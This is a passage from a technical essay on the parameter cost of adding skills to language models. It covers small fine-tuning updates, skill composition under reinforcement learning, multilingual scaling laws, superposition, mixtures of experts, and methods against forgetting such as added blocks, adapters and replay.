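Two of their other results support this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of what full fine-tuning achieved, as we would expect if they already had more relevant knowledge. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Meta's Llama models, possibly because Qwen's training text had included similar problems. With 100 trained parameters, a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters scored 74% on GSM8K, and a Llama model of about the same size scored 60%.

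All of these tests were in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues say the results may not carry over to science or creative writing. But the base model doesn't have to be especially large. *Tina* reports that low-rank adapters and reinforcement learning improved the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by more than 20%.

### The cost of the base model

A supporter of the growth argument can reply that these updates only bring out a skill the model already has. The model may have used billions of parameters to learn mathematics during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. If so, the 13 parameters only switch the skill on, and most of the parameters it depends on are in the base model.

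This objection is right about what the experiments measure. If a base model takes $B$ parameters and each later skill adds $s_i$, the total for $n$ skills is

$$B + s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n$$

Small-update experiments measure one $s_i$ for a particular base model, not how large $B$ has to be. The growth argument is about what happens as the number of skills rises, so a large $B$ supports it only if $B$ has to keep growing. A thousand updates of 196 parameters each would total 196,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the model's 7.6 billion, but a thousand rank-1 adapters of 3 million parameters each would total 3 billion, which is no longer negligible.

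To find out whether training can add a skill, researchers first have to check that the model doesn't have it. One attempt isn't enough. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts looks incapable on a test with one try. With 64 tries, it has a 47% chance of at least one success, and with 256 tries a 92% chance.

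Several teams have compared models this way before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the gap narrows as the number of attempts increases. They concluded that the training had only made existing solutions more frequent. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object that the base model could often already solve the test problems, so there was little incentive for it to learn anything new. A better experiment needs an invented task that cannot have appeared in the pre-training data.

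### Combining skills

Yuan and colleagues built such a task around combinations of skills. Combining skills could let a model do far more without a matching increase in what it stores. In the quanta model, each skill has its own share of a network's parameters, but a network that can combine skills doesn't need a separate share for every combination. With 1,000 skills, there are $10^{15}$ ordered sequences of five, about 700 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text. If a model can carry out most such sequences, it must be combining skills, because its training text cannot have contained them all. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal used this kind of reasoning in their 2023 theory of how skills emerge in language models. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) similarly points out that developers can't teach every combination separately, because the number of combinations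 grows exponentially with their length.

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by reordering it or removing some of its letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model learned what each function does by solving examples with the definitions in view, then training on its own correct solutions with the definitions removed. In the second, it practised applying one function to the output of another and was told only whether its answer was right or wrong. They tested it on functions left out of the second stage.

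A model that practised only single functions in the second stage got about 90% of those right, but solved fewer than 25% of problems with two functions and almost none with three. The model that practised pairs solved 64% of problems with two functions, about 30% with three and 15% with four, though it had never practised more than two. Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on correct written solutions to the same pairs, but it solved only 15% of problems with two functions and never more than 2.6% with three.

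Twenty-five functions can form 625 ordered pairs and 15,625 ordered triples. The model solved many of these without new parameters and without practising most of them. What it learned also helped with Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Practice on strings raised accuracy on harder Countdown problems to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the game's basic steps.

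This is good evidence that training can add a skill, because the functions were new and the model could almost never solve the longer problems before training. The skill is still incomplete. If a model got 90% of single steps right and its errors were independent, it would solve 73% of problems with three functions, but Yuan and colleagues measured only 30%.

### Where combination fails

Models often learn the parts of a task without learning to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on lists, trees and other data structures. One group of models practised single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of a list, while another practised whole sequences of operations. The practice problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

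Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved performance on them and usually maintained or improved it on single operations. The gap was widest for tasks that split into branches whose results had to be merged at the end. Models trained only on the separate steps did those steps almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the whole task soon fell almost to zero. Even models trained on whole tasks did much worse as the tasks got longer.

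He and colleagues give two reasons. Errors accumulate, so a model that gets 95% of steps right will complete a 30-step sequence correctly only 21% of the time. A long sequence also produces intermediate results unlike any in the single-step exercises, which the model may handle badly.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. The exceptions were pairs of closely related skills that the models had practised enough.

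In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had trained on examples with two linked problems then learned to solve chains of three to five through reinforcement learning. Models that had learned the separate steps but seen no linked examples did not improve at all. The paper notes that this conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) also found that examples mattered more than reinforcement learning. The models had to write programs that transform coloured grids, using 119 basic operations. Before fine-tuning, they solved none of the two-step problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Ma and Anand noticed that many problems that seem to need two steps have a one-step solution. For instance, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees.

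They therefore compared examples that really needed two steps with examples that had such shortcuts. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the first kind raised the share of two-step problems solved within 64 attempts to 18.3%, while the second kind raised it to less than 1%. With 250 examples of the first kind, the share reached 33.6%. Model size made less difference than the quality of the examples, with results ranging from 17% to 25% across models from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

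Reinforcement learning added only 2.1 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and it did not help the models write longer programs. When Ma and Anand added 500 examples of three-step problems, the models solved 10.6% of such problems, up from 1.0%, but their success rate on four-step problems barely changed, from 1.4% to 2.4%. These results come from a workshop poster, and Ma and Anand have not yet released the full paper and code. If the results hold up, models can learn to combine skills one level at a time but don't automatically learn to combine any number of them.

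### Why the experiments disagree

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for these conflicting results. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that can perform each step and sometimes solves the whole task. Qu found models that performed every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because none of their attempts at the whole task succeeded. A few worked examples were enough to produce some successes, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains.

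The formula for the information in a mark predicts this. In Ma and Anand's experiments, models trained only on one-step programs never solved a two-step problem, so their marks carried no information. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the model could already solve some problems with two functions, and with practice it did so more often. It then solved longer problems that it had almost never solved before.

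Pre-training still complicates most of these studies, since nobody knows everything that a commercial model has read. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) avoids this by controlling pre-training as well. Its models learned an artificial language with a known set of rules for rewriting expressions, and had to write out every step. Reinforcement learning first made single rewriting steps more reliable. The models then began to combine several steps into shorter, valid procedures, which they went on to use consistently. For this, pre-training had to include examples of how to use the rules in sequence as well as the individual rules.

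These experiments undermine the claim that fine-tuning can only bring out complete skills a model already has. They also show that new skills depend heavily on existing component skills. Yuan and colleagues had to teach their model all 25 functions before it could combine them, and the model had to store them in its parameters. If each function takes 200 characters of code at 8 bits per character, the 25 definitions contain 40,000 bits, which would take up 20,000 parameters at 2 bits each. An 8-billion-parameter model has room for hundreds of thousands of such sets if it stores nothing else.

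Neither the experiments with 13 parameters nor those with invented functions show how few parameters a new skill needs. Morris and colleagues tested very small updates on mathematics that their models already partly knew, while Yuan and colleagues taught a new skill but did not look for the smallest update that could teach it. Repeating their second stage with adapters of different sizes would show how many parameters a model must train to learn to combine functions, and using smaller base models would show how much the skill also relies on the base model's parameters.

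## Many tasks in one network: sharing, interference and mixtures of experts

A general model holds many skills in the same parameters, so learning a new skill can affect how well it performs the old ones. Suppose a network has a single adjustable number, $w$, shared by two tasks. Task A's error is $(w-1)^2$ and task B's is $(w-3)^2$, so training on A moves $w$ towards 1 and training on B moves it towards 3. With equal practice, $w$ settles at 2, where each task has an error of 1. If A gets three times as much practice as B, $w$ settles at 1.5, which lowers A's error but raises B's. This conflict between tasks is called interference. It would not arise if both tasks worked best at the same value of $w$, because one parameter could then give zero error on both.

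A second parameter removes the conflict. If the network adds $v$ to $w$ whenever the input belongs to task B, training can set $w$ to 1 and $v$ to 2, and both errors disappear. A single 16-bit parameter has enough bits to store both a 1 and a 3, but the original network can't use one value for task A and the other for task B. Interference can therefore force a network to grow long before it reaches the limit set by the counting bound.

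Most real tasks share some structure and conflict elsewhere. Researchers have measured this balance most carefully for languages, which have different words but describe the same world.

### Adding languages to a model

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues trained networks of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages and tested whether each could tell if one sentence followed from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Every further addition hurt, and average accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality.

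A larger network partly reduced the curse. Widening the network by a quarter, which adds at most 56% to its parameters, let a model with 30 languages match the one with 7. Widening it by half was not enough for 100 languages. Conneau and colleagues blamed the vocabulary, because all 100 languages shared the same 150,000 tokens. In a separate test, accuracy rose by 2.8% when they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the parameter count constant. Better training of an earlier multilingual model raised accuracy by nearly four points, about as much as it had fallen in the move from 7 languages to 100. Some of the curse therefore came from how the team had divided and trained the parameters, not from a shortage of them.

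Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, turned the curse into a scaling law. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, including mixtures of up to 50 languages with equal amounts of text in each. For $K$ languages, $N$ parameters and $D_t$ tokens of text per language, the loss in each language was approximately

$$L = L_\infty + A\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\frac{K^{\psi}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

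With one language, this is the formula Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla. The exponent $\phi$ was 0.11, so adding languages makes the shortage of parameters worse. But $\psi$ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model also learns others.

To add languages with the least computation and without raising the loss in any of them, a developer has to hold both fractions constant. The number of parameters must then grow as $K^{\phi/\alpha}$, and the text per language as $K^{\psi/\beta}$. *ATLAS*, a summary for developers (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), gives the result for a doubling of languages, and the paper gives it for a fourfold increase. The last row of the table uses the same exponents to extend these results.

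| Increase in languages | Parameters | Total training text | Text per language | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times | 1.66 times | 83% | 1.96 times |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.74 times | 68% | 3.8 times |
| 16 times | 1.9 times | 7.6 times | 47% | 14.7 times |

The number of parameters needed grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of languages. Going from one language to two takes 18% more parameters, but from 50 to 51 only about 0.5% more. Total training text also grows more slowly than the number of languages, while the computation for training grows almost in proportion to the number of languages.

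The fitted curve never becomes flat, so it still gives weak support to the argument that models must grow. The curve may also underestimate the size needed for very large numbers of languages. Grammar and meaning overlap between languages, but the link between a word and its meaning is mostly arbitrary, so a model has to store it as a fact. Suppose each language has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and each word takes 40 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, each language needs a million parameters for its words, and 7,000 unrelated languages would need 7 billion. This requirement grows in proportion to the number of languages, so it must eventually overtake any curve that rises as a fourth root. Few of the world's languages have enough text to test this.

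### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on pairs of languages and measured how much text each model needed to match a model trained on one language. A score of zero means the second language neither helped nor harmed the first. Pairs that share a writing system averaged −0.23, and pairs that don't averaged −0.39. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language. Most of these scores are estimates from experiments that took less computation, because the team directly measured only about 80 pairs.

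Help between languages is often one-sided. Across all pairs, the correlation between help in one direction and help in the other was close to zero (−0.11). The scores also improved as models got larger, as expected if interference comes partly from limited capacity. That may explain why the average pair did worse together even though $\psi$ indicates a benefit from sharing. The pair scores combine the benefit of common structure with the harm from limited capacity, while the scaling law separates the two effects.

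An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, proposes that the loss for each language family depends only on that family's share of the training text, regardless of the other languages included. The study tested this on more than 100 models and 23 languages. When Longpre and colleagues fitted both this law and their own to their experiments, the earlier law explained 70% of the variation in loss for new mixtures of languages, and theirs explained 82%. Treating language families as independent is therefore a fair approximation, but it ignores some real transfer between them.

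Theory suggests that part of the extra capacity needed for more languages could be very small. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a network represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its structure intact. The paper still finds the curse in trained models, where its severity depends on the data, the computation and the evaluation method. The proof also doesn't establish how many parameters a network needs to map each language into that space.

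### More features than dimensions

A network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the network's width. It represents a feature, such as a word or a concept, as a direction in the space of these vectors. If two features have directions at right angles, the network can read one without picking up any of the other. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions that are all at right angles to each other. Superposition means using more than $m$ directions and accepting some overlap between them.

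For example, a network can represent three features in a plane by giving each a vector of length 1, with the vectors 120 degrees apart. When several features are active at once, the network adds their vectors. To read a feature, it multiplies each number in the summed vector by the matching number in that feature's vector, then adds the results.

- If only one feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Networks commonly replace negative values with zero, which leaves exactly the right answer.
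- If two features are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network picks out the right features, but at half strength.
- If all three are active, their vectors cancel out and the network reads nothing.

Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once. Text meets this condition because any one sentence involves very few of the concepts a model represents.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effect in a small artificial network in 2022. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, adapted that network to ask what superposition does to scaling laws. They start from a known limit on overlap. If $\nu$ vectors of length 1 share a space of $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

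$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}}$$

or more. For three vectors in a plane this is 0.5, so the arrangement above is the best possible. When there are far more features than dimensions, the limit approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$. In a network with a width of 4,096, that is an overlap of only 1/64. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as $1/m$, and doubling the width halves it.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition in their artificial network by changing how training adjusted the length of the vectors. With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, much as in the quanta model, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and its loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions.

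Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted value of 1.

In the quanta model, a larger model learns skills that a smaller one lacks. With strong superposition, the smaller model already represents the same features, and the larger one represents them with less noise. A network can then add a feature without a new slot for it, but this slightly increases interference among the others. Reducing that interference takes many more parameters. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as the width to the power of 2.52, so halving the error by doubling the width would take nearly six times as many parameters.

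Superposition is also subject to the counting bound, because each direction is a list of $m$ learned numbers that the network has to store. The evidence from real models is also about tokens, which are much simpler than skills. Liu and colleagues left out the layers that process the representations, and suggest that the limits of those layers may matter more in models above 70 billion parameters.

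### Gato and later generalist agents

Languages resemble one another more than most tasks do. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network trained on much more varied tasks. Gato played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It converted everything into tokens, including pieces of images, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints. A short demonstration at the start of the input usually showed it which task to do.

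Gato had 1.18 billion parameters, a size its designers chose so that it could control a real robot without delay. It learned 604 tasks, but many were similar. For instance, 254 took place in the same simulated 3D world. On more than 450 tasks, Gato scored over 50% on a scale where 0% matches random play and 100% matches the specialist system that produced its training examples.

Atari offers the clearest comparison with a specialist. Reed and colleagues trained a second network, the same size as Gato, only on 51 Atari games. It beat the average human at 44 of them, whereas Gato did so at only 23. In the specialist's other seven games, the play in the training examples was worse than the average human's, so the specialist had learned all it could from them.

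Limited capacity, interference between tasks or too little practice on Atari games could each explain why Gato did worse. Those games supplied only about a fifth of its training sequences. Reed and colleagues suspected that a larger Gato would do better. They had trained versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones scored higher after the same amount of training.

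They also tested whether learning some tasks helped with others. They withheld four tasks, trained 364-million-parameter models on different selections of the remaining data, and then fine-tuned each model on a few examples of a withheld task. Training on all the remaining data worked best for balancing a pole on a cart. Training only on text and images was worse than no earlier training for a simulated assembly task, but it helped with a task in the 3D world, whose pictures look fairly natural. None of the earlier training helped with the Atari game Boxing, perhaps because its graphics look like nothing else in the data.

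In O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* (2022), a commentator on Gato asked whether a general intelligence would need thousands of tasks or millions, and whether anyone could list them, and recommended specialised training on top of a shared base model. The commentator was assuming that developers must add each task separately. *RoboCat* (2023) describes Gato's successor in robotics, a model for controlling robot arms that also has 1.18 billion parameters. It learned 240 tasks in its main training and 13 more through fine-tuning. Each added task on a real robot needed 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations but no extra parameters.

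According to *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), no work had yet shown that a generalist agent could apply what it learned in one domain to another. By 2025, researchers were building models that combined work on computer screens with physical tasks. *OmniActor* (2025) lists several, including GEA and NaviMaster. GEA handles games, navigation, screen control and robotics, while NaviMaster treats screen work and movement through a space as the same type of decision problem.

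*SEAgent* (2025) trained one model by trial and error to operate several computer programs, but the model did worse than specialists that had each practised on a single program. The researchers then started with the specialists, trained one model on their successful attempts, and let that model practise on all the programs. This generalist did better than the specialists combined. A single model could evidently hold all these skills, so the first generalist's weaker performance looks more like a failure of training than a lack of capacity.

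### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture of experts gives different inputs partly separate parameters. In an ordinary transformer, the attention part of each layer passes its result to a single feed-forward part. A mixture of experts replaces that part with many, called experts, which may be smaller or the same size. Each token then goes through four steps:

1. The attention part produces a vector $x$ for the token.
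2. A small component called the router multiplies $x$ by a learned vector $r_j$ for each expert $j$, which gives every expert a score.
3. The experts with the highest scores, often two or eight of them, process the token. The others do nothing.
4. The layer combines the results and passes them on to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

If a layer has 64 experts with 10 million parameters each and uses two experts per token, it stores 640 million expert parameters (its total parameters) but uses only 20 million for each token (its active parameters). Doubling the number of experts doubles the storage but hardly changes the computation per token. All the experts have to stay readily accessible, because the next token may need any of them.

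Training adjusts the router and the experts together to lower the loss, without anyone assigning subjects such as French or chemistry to particular experts. The choice of expert can change from token to token and from layer to layer.

### What extra experts improve

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared mixtures of experts with ordinary (dense) networks on a memory task and a reasoning task. In the memory task, the networks learned phone books of random names and eight-digit numbers. The largest phone book a network could recall with 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, regardless of how many it used per token. A mixture with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense network with ten times as many. This agrees with the results on obscure facts.

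In the reasoning task, the networks had to find the shortest path between two points in an unfamiliar graph, a set of 50 points with links between some of them. Extra experts hardly improved accuracy, which depended on active parameters. Dense networks improved steadily as they got wider.

Jelassi and colleagues explain both results mathematically. To memorize $n$ random yes-or-no labels, a mixture can divide them among $K$ experts, so that each stores about $n/K$. If the vectors have length $m$, the router needs another $Km$ parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a mixture of 1,000 experts needs roughly two million active parameters to memorize a billion labels for vectors of length 1,000, while a dense network needs about a billion. Both networks have about a billion parameters in total.

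For some graph problems, a single-layer network below a certain width provably fails, however many experts it has. The attention part has to fit what it has gathered about the graph into one vector before any expert receives it. If the vector is too short, it loses information that no expert can recover. The proof covers only one layer, so a deeper network might still solve the problem in stages.

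The pattern was similar when Jelassi and colleagues trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text. Scores on factual questions depended on total parameters. On mathematics and common sense, mixtures of experts did worse than dense models with the same total parameters. But at the same loss, the two kinds of model reasoned about equally well, and the mixtures knew more facts.

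That last comparison matters because mixtures reach a given loss with less computation. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) adds sparsity, the share of the network that stays inactive for each token, to the Chinchilla formula. At every computing budget in the study, greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss, and the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones. If reasoning follows loss as it did in Jelassi's experiments, a sparse model should reason better than a dense one trained with the same computation, although it will need more memory.

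*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggests a theoretical reason why having many experts does little harm. In its analysis, using more experts per token lets a network represent a more complicated function but makes that function harder to learn from limited data. The total number of experts, $M$, affects the error only through the router, whose contribution with $k$ active experts is proportional to $k \log(eM/k)$. With eight active experts, a 16-fold increase in the total, from 64 to 1,024, slightly less than doubles this contribution.

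Developers already use very sparse designs. The experiments in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) activate 8 of 288 experts for each token, or less than 3%. The researchers took this ratio from earlier studies and large published models, not from a finding that it was best at the sizes they tested, because they wanted their results to apply to training runs more than 3,000 times the size of their own. So the evidence for high sparsity at the largest scales rests partly on extrapolation and on what other developers have chosen.

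### Do mixtures of experts concede the case for specialists?

Supporters of specialised systems can argue that mixtures of experts support their case, because developers would have no reason to divide a model's parameters if one set could serve every purpose equally well. These designs do rely on most of the parameters being of little use for any one token. They also reduce interference, because training on a token changes only the experts that processed it and the parts that all tokens share.

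But the experts behave more like extra storage for a single general system than like the specialists Goldfeder and colleagues have in mind. They learn together, toward the same goal, and none of them can do a job alone. They all depend on the same attention layers and the same representation of tokens. If they were specialists in separate skills, adding more should have helped with mathematics at least as much as with facts, but Jelassi and colleagues found that it helped more with facts.

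The scaling law for languages allows a rough comparison between one shared model and 16 specialist models, each trained on one language. To do equally well in all 16 languages, the shared model would need about twice as many parameters as one specialist, or an eighth of the specialists' combined total. Training it would take 14.7 times the computation of training one specialist, only slightly less than training all 16. It would also need about twice as much computation per token as a specialist, so a company that needs only one language would pay for capacity it doesn't use.

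Whether that company should start from a general model depends on how much training it can afford. For models with 2 billion parameters, Longpre and colleagues compared fine-tuning a multilingual model on one language with training a new model on that language alone. Fine-tuning gave better results until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Beyond that, the model trained from scratch did better, even though the multilingual model had already been trained on a trillion tokens. Longpre and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. Larger models took more computation to reach this crossover, so the advantage of starting from a general model lasted longer.

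## Adding abilities after training, with and without new parameters

The scaling law for languages describes models that learn all their languages together, but developers often want a finished model to learn something new, such as an unfamiliar programming language. Retraining from scratch on the old and new material together would be very expensive, so they train the finished model further on the new material alone. The model then usually gets worse at things it could do before. This loss, called forgetting, gives developers a reason to add parameters even to a model with spare capacity.

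### How a network forgets

In the earlier example of interference, task A pulls the shared parameter $w$ towards 1 and task B pulls it towards 3. If the network trains on A first and then only on B, $w$ ends at 3 and A's error is $(3-1)^2 = 4$, four times what it is after equal training on both. B's examples contain no information about A, so nothing in the second stage of training keeps $w$ from moving all the way to 3.

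A network can forget task A even when it has enough capacity for both tasks. Suppose it also has the parameter $v$, which it adds to $w$ for task B. After training on A, $w$ is 1 and $v$ is 0. Training on B reduces $(w+v-3)^2$ by raising both parameters equally, to $w=2$ and $v=1$. B's error falls to zero, but A's rises to 1. Setting $w=1$ and $v=2$ would have solved both tasks. The developer could have found that solution by holding $w$ fixed while training $v$, or by mixing some of A's examples into the training on B. Most remedies for forgetting are versions of these two methods.

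To measure forgetting, researchers test a model on old tasks before and after the new training. A lower score doesn't always mean the model has lost knowledge. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, to translate between English and French. Its accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, fell almost to zero. Each WinoGrande question has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about half right. The fine-tuned model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, and exact-match scoring counts answers in any other form as errors.

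### Adding columns, blocks and experts

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task its own network, which they called a column. Once a column has learned its task, its parameters stay fixed. For the next task, the researchers add a column with random parameters, and each of its layers takes input from the earlier columns as well as from its own column. The new column can use what the old ones learned but cannot alter it, so learning a new task never causes the system to forget an old one. Someone has to specify the current task, because the system can't otherwise select the right column.

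Networks with added columns did not always learn better than ordinary fine-tuned ones. On Atari games, a two-column network scored on average 132% of what a new network scored, and a fully fine-tuned network scored 133%. On 3D mazes, the averages were 491% with two columns and 235% with full fine-tuning, but a few mazes account for most of that gap, since the medians were 115% and 112%.

The number of columns grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and the number of links between them grows faster. If every column connects to all earlier ones, $n$ tasks require $n(n-1)/2$ sets of links. If each column has 1,000 units per layer, then after 1,000 tasks a single layer would have a billion parameters in the columns and about 500 billion in the links. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) reduces each set of links from $d^2$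 parameters to $2rd$, where $d$ is the layer's width and $r$ is a small rank, as in LoRA. It also learns a gate for each earlier column, so that a new skill uses only the columns that help. With a rank of 8, the 500 billion link parameters would shrink to 8 billion, though their number would still grow with the square of the number of tasks.

Developers can also insert new layers into a single network. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) started from Meta's Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters in 32 blocks of layers, and added a block after every fourth one. Each block adds its result to its input, so the new blocks, whose output matrices started as zeros, changed nothing at first. The researchers then trained only the eight new blocks on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The enlarged model, with 8.3 billion parameters, solved 29% of the problems in a programming test, up from 13%, while its average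 on five general tests went from 58.3 to 58.6. Code Llama, which Meta made by training the whole of Llama 2 on 500 billion tokens, solved 34% of the programming problems, but its average on the general tests was 46.7.

Every token passes through all the blocks of such a model, so no one has to choose the right part. This also means the model's old answers may change even if the old blocks are kept fixed. In a second experiment, the *LLaMA Pro* team trained Llama 2 on legal text in several ways and tested whether it could spot unfair clauses in terms of service.

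| Method | General average | Unfair clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | not reported |
| Fine-tune all parameters | 55.0 | 70.6 |
| LoRA adapter | 58.2 | 65.3 |
| Add experts | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| Add 8 blocks | 56.7 | 75.1 |
| Add 32 blocks | 56.5 | 73.9 |

Adding eight blocks caused roughly half as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning, and the model also learned more about law. Training an adapter with about as many parameters as the eight blocks led to less forgetting than the blocks did, but also less learning, so the number of new parameters alone does not determine how much a model learns and forgets. Adding 32 blocks instead of eight brought no improvement.

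Each expert a developer adds increases the model's storage, but the old experts can stay fixed while the router learns to use the new ones. The router is a weak point because, as it changes, it may send familiar tokens to the wrong experts.

Adila and colleagues widened existing layers. They made a second copy of the units in a feed-forward layer and halved the weights on both copies' outputs, which leaves the sum as it was:

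$$\tfrac{1}{2}YW + \tfrac{1}{2}YW = YW$$

Here $Y$ is the output of the original units and $W$ is the matrix applied to it next. The team then trained only the copies, which start with everything the originals had learned. On translation and two other language tasks, the widened model learned about as well as a fully fine-tuned one and kept nearly all its accuracy on WinoGrande. The copies were about 60% of the original model's size, or 30% when the team widened only the nine or ten layers that mattered most. Mathematics needed more widened layers than the other tasks. It worked best when some of the original parameters were trained too, but this caused a little forgetting.

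### A thousand skills as adapters

Adapters are the smallest of these additions. Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters and each new skill gets an adapter of 0.1% of that, or 7 million. A thousand adapters add up to 7 billion parameters, which doubles the stored total. At 16 bits per parameter, the adapters take up 14 gigabytes. But only one adapter is used at a time, so the computation per token rises by about 0.1%.

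The table compares this with other ways of storing 1,000 skills. It assumes that each skill needs the same addition as the first, which nobody has tested at this scale. Also, *LLaMA Pro*'s eight blocks learned two whole subjects rather than one narrow skill.

| Design | Parameters added per skill | Total after 1,000 skills | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned copy | 7 billion | 7 trillion | 7 billion |
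| Widened layers, at 30% | 2.1 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| Eight new blocks | 1.3 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Adapter, at 0.1% | 7 million | 14 billion | 7 billion |

In every row, the total grows in proportion to the number of skills, as the growth argument predicts. But if each adapter adds 0.1% to the model's size, a thousand new skills would only double it. Some skills would need much less than 0.1%, as the experiments with 13 parameters suggest, although an adapter that stores many facts might need more.

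Forgetting is not a problem as long as the system can switch the adapter off, because the original model is unchanged. The difficulty is knowing which adapter to switch on. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) lists this and the growth in size among the main challenges for any system with one expert per task. The selector can be small. If it stores a vector of 4,096 numbers for each of the 1,000 adapters, it needs about 4 million parameters, fewer than a single adapter.

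Tasks that need two skills at once are harder. There are 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 skills, and storing a separate adapter for each pair would take 500 times as much space as the original model. The system could switch on two single-skill adapters together, but nobody trained them to work together and their changes may clash. A developer could also add all 1,000 adapters permanently into the original matrices. The model would be no larger, but every change would affect every input, so it would lose the protection that comes from storing the adapters separately.

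### Replaying old material

In the example with $w$ and $v$, mixing in old examples, a method called replay, worked without any new parameters. Replay usually requires the old training data, which may be enormous or secret. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, avoided this requirement by using text the model generated. Before each new round of training, they saved a copy of the model and let it generate text, which resembles the data it learned from. They then trained the model on the new material while penalising it for departing from the copy's predictions on the generated text.

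Researchers taught a transformer with 2 million parameters four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, it lost each skill as it learned the next, but with replay it kept all four. The researchers also taught Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, to a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on tests of science and general knowledge, but replay prevented almost all of the loss.

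Replay does take extra time. In most of these experiments, the model processed one old text for every four new ones. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that a model with more experience has more to replay, so the amount of replay grows even if the network stays the same size. Marek and colleagues' results don't resolve this objection, because most of their experiments added only one new task.

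### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on written examples. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Both methods reached similar scores on the new task, but the benchmark scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning, while the model trained on written examples lost a substantial part of its old abilities.

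Their explanation is that many different sets of answers can be correct, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. They measure closeness with the KL divergence between the original probabilities, $p$, and the new ones, $q$:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

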